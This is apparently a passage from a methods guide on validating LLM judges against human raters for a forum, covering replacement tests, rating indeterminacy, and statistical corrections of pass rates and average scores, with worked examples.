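Some researchers treat the choice between a judge and another human rater as a statistical test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one with four steps:

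1. Leave out one human rater and measure, on each text, how close that rater and the judge each come to the remaining raters.
2. Count the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close, and the share on which the human is. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share exceeds the human's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

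Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. Suppose an expert is at least as close on 80 percent of texts and the judge on 65 percent. With the allowance of 0.2, the judge only has to beat 60 percent, so it wins if there are enough texts to rule out chance. A judge that passes may therefore be somewhat worse than a person but cheap enough to be worth using. The test needs at least three raters and usually between 50 and 100 texts.

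On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed. The dataset most like the forum contains replies to queer teenagers seeking support, which experts had rated on ten criteria. All six models passed on sensitivity, but all six failed on the same four others. The criteria models struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A forum should test each norm separately, because a pass on the whole rubric can hide a failure on the norm that matters most.

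A judge can also pass the test by rarely criticising anything. Human raters gave 89 percent of the SummEval summaries full marks for factual consistency, and a small Mistral model passed the test on that criterion because it gave full marks almost as often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts with rarer verdicts. They also prove that a judge does best on their test by always predicting the majority verdict, or the mean for numerical scores. They suggest protecting minority views by giving more weight to minority raters or to texts that a single rater flags.

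*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same members rate every text, which few forums could meet. The method repeatedly draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and compares the agreement before and after. By default, the judge passes if the test reliably shows that disagreement rises by no more than 10 percent. If members' Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall no lower than 0.56.

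With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. On DICES-350, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. Of these four, only Gemma-3-12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

A failure doesn't prove that those three judges misread Latinx raters' views, because the evidence may only have been too noisy to rule out a loss of agreement. Agreement on DICES-350 was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test. In their simulations, random scores could pass when human agreement was below 0.1. No replacement test can detect a mistake that the judge and the human raters share.

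### When several ratings are defensible

These tests assume that each rater has one answer. Suppose 60 members of the forum think a reply is acceptable, 10 think it is unacceptable, and 30 think either verdict is reasonable. If members must choose one verdict, approval could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent, depending on how those 30 choose. A judge whose uncertainty matches the members' will look wrong if it resolves that uncertainty differently.

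*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. In this example, 90 members would include "acceptable" and 40 would include "unacceptable", and researchers could compare both figures with the judge's. Adding a "maybe" option for cases where both verdicts are reasonable keeps the same information. In the paper's simulations, one rating per text with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

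The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges chosen with ratings that forced a single answer performed 31 percent worse than judges chosen with ratings that allowed several. An earlier experiment on toxic comments had only single-answer ratings, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted another answer.

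### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that fails some of these tests may still be useful if members rate enough texts to measure its mistakes. Suppose it passes 70 percent of a generator's replies. It passes 90 percent of the replies that members would accept (a sensitivity of 0.90). It fails 60 percent of the replies that members would reject (a specificity of 0.60) and passes the other 40 percent.

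If the true share of acceptable replies is θ, then

0.90θ + 0.40(1 − θ) = 0.70,

so θ = 0.60. In general,

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Among 100 replies, the judge passes 54 of the 60 acceptable ones and 16 of the 40 unacceptable ones, so it passes 70 replies when only 60 are acceptable. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the total for the judge's error rates, using a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They also add a margin of error that allows for uncertainty about those rates.

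That uncertainty can make the judge useless. Suppose members rate 200 random replies from the same batch, accepting 120 and rejecting 80, and the moderators use these ratings to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other replies, the variance of the corrected rate is

(0.40² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 80 + 0.60² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 120) ÷ 0.50² = 0.003.

The standard error is the square root of this, or 5.5 percentage points. Members' ratings alone also give an estimate of 60 percent, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200), or 3.5 points. The correction would need about 500 member ratings to be as precise as 200 member ratings alone.

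The corrected judge does better than members' ratings alone only if its sensitivity and specificity are both at least about 0.85, assuming the two are equal and half of the replies are acceptable. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction is more useful when the member ratings come from an older batch. If members accepted 80 percent of last year's replies, they may accept a quite different share of a new generator's replies. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity may still apply, and if they do, the formula gives the right rate for the new batch on average.

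But a new generator may make mistakes that the judge catches less often, such as inventing dead relatives. If specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.40, the judge would pass 78 percent of the new replies, and the old correction would give 76 percent when the true figure is 60. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to justify using one set of human ratings to correct scores for several models. It also warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the result of a close comparison.

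### Correcting an average score

Average scores need a different correction. Suppose a judge gives 2,000 replies an average of 62. Members rate a random 100 of them and give an average of 41, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 64. The judge's scores for those replies are 23 points too high on average, so the estimate for the whole batch is 62 − 23 = 39. This "difference estimator" is the basis of prediction-powered inference.

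Writing the sum as 41 + (62 − 64) = 39 makes the judge's contribution clearer. The 41 comes from members' ratings, and the judge's scores show only that the 100 replies were probably about 2 points better than the whole batch.

Because the judge scored all 2,000 replies, its average for the batch has no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from measuring the gap between members and the judge on only 100 replies. The variance of that gap is

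s_M² + s_J² − 2 × r × s_M × s_J,

where s_M and s_J are the standard deviations of members' and the judge's scores, and r is their correlation. The standard error of the estimate is the square root of this variance divided by 100. It is slightly too large here, since the 100 replies are already 5 percent of the batch.

Suppose members' scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the judge's scores have one of 15. The mean of 100 member ratings alone then has a standard error of 20 ÷ √100, or 2.0.

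| Correlation between judge and members | Standard error after correction | Member ratings needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 276 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 151 |
| 0.375 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 79 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 64 |

The judge doesn't change the estimate's precision when the correlation equals s_J ÷ (2 × s_M), which is 0.375 here, and makes the estimate less precise when the correlation is lower. Members' scores for the Xichangana stories had a standard deviation of only 4.5, so a judge whose scores had a standard deviation above 9 couldn't make the estimate more precise even if its scores correlated perfectly with members' scores.

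Moderators can avoid this loss by multiplying the judge's adjustment of −2 points by r × s_M ÷ s_J. When the correlation r is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.8 and the estimate becomes 39.4. When r is 0.2, the estimate is 40.5 with a standard error of 1.96, so using the judge barely reduces the number of member ratings needed.

These standard errors don't account for which members were chosen as raters. Suppose the same five people rated all 100 replies, and members' severity varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. That variation alone contributes a standard error of 10 ÷ √5, or 4.5 points, which is much larger than any reduction the judge could provide. Recruiting more members would help more than adding texts or improving the judge.

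The correction also applies only to average scores, because the judge may overrate some kinds of reply more than others. A comparison of two generators needs member ratings for a sample from each, because the judge may overrate one generator's replies more than the other's.

### Which tests researchers have run

Researchers have mostly run the tests that need the least work from community members, such as repeating a prompt or shuffling answers, which require no members. Testing imitations or edited values requires members to write, check and rate texts. The table gives examples, but an empty cell doesn't prove that nobody has run the test.

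| Test | Member ratings | Deliberative panels | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated judgements | Ghafouri and colleagues found many inconsistent ratings | – | Yagubyan, and Zhu and Zhang, found unstable verdicts |
| Agreement with other people | Ochieng and colleagues measured it in five communities | Joseph and colleagues tested two raters on new texts after discussion, but not for values | Ochieng and colleagues found large differences between communities |
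| Real against random answers | – | – | Krishnappa and colleagues found large gaps on an easy test |
| Members' texts against imitations | – | – | – |
| Values altered, style kept | – | – | Only the reverse: Tripathi and colleagues changed style and often changed the verdict |
| Influence of length | – | – | Krishnappa and colleagues found a mild effect in one of three judges |
| Prediction of acceptance | – | Konya and colleagues put policies, not texts, to a public vote | Goyal and colleagues used past votes, with modest success |
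| Replacement of a human rater | People are the benchmark | – | Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues found that results depend on the task |
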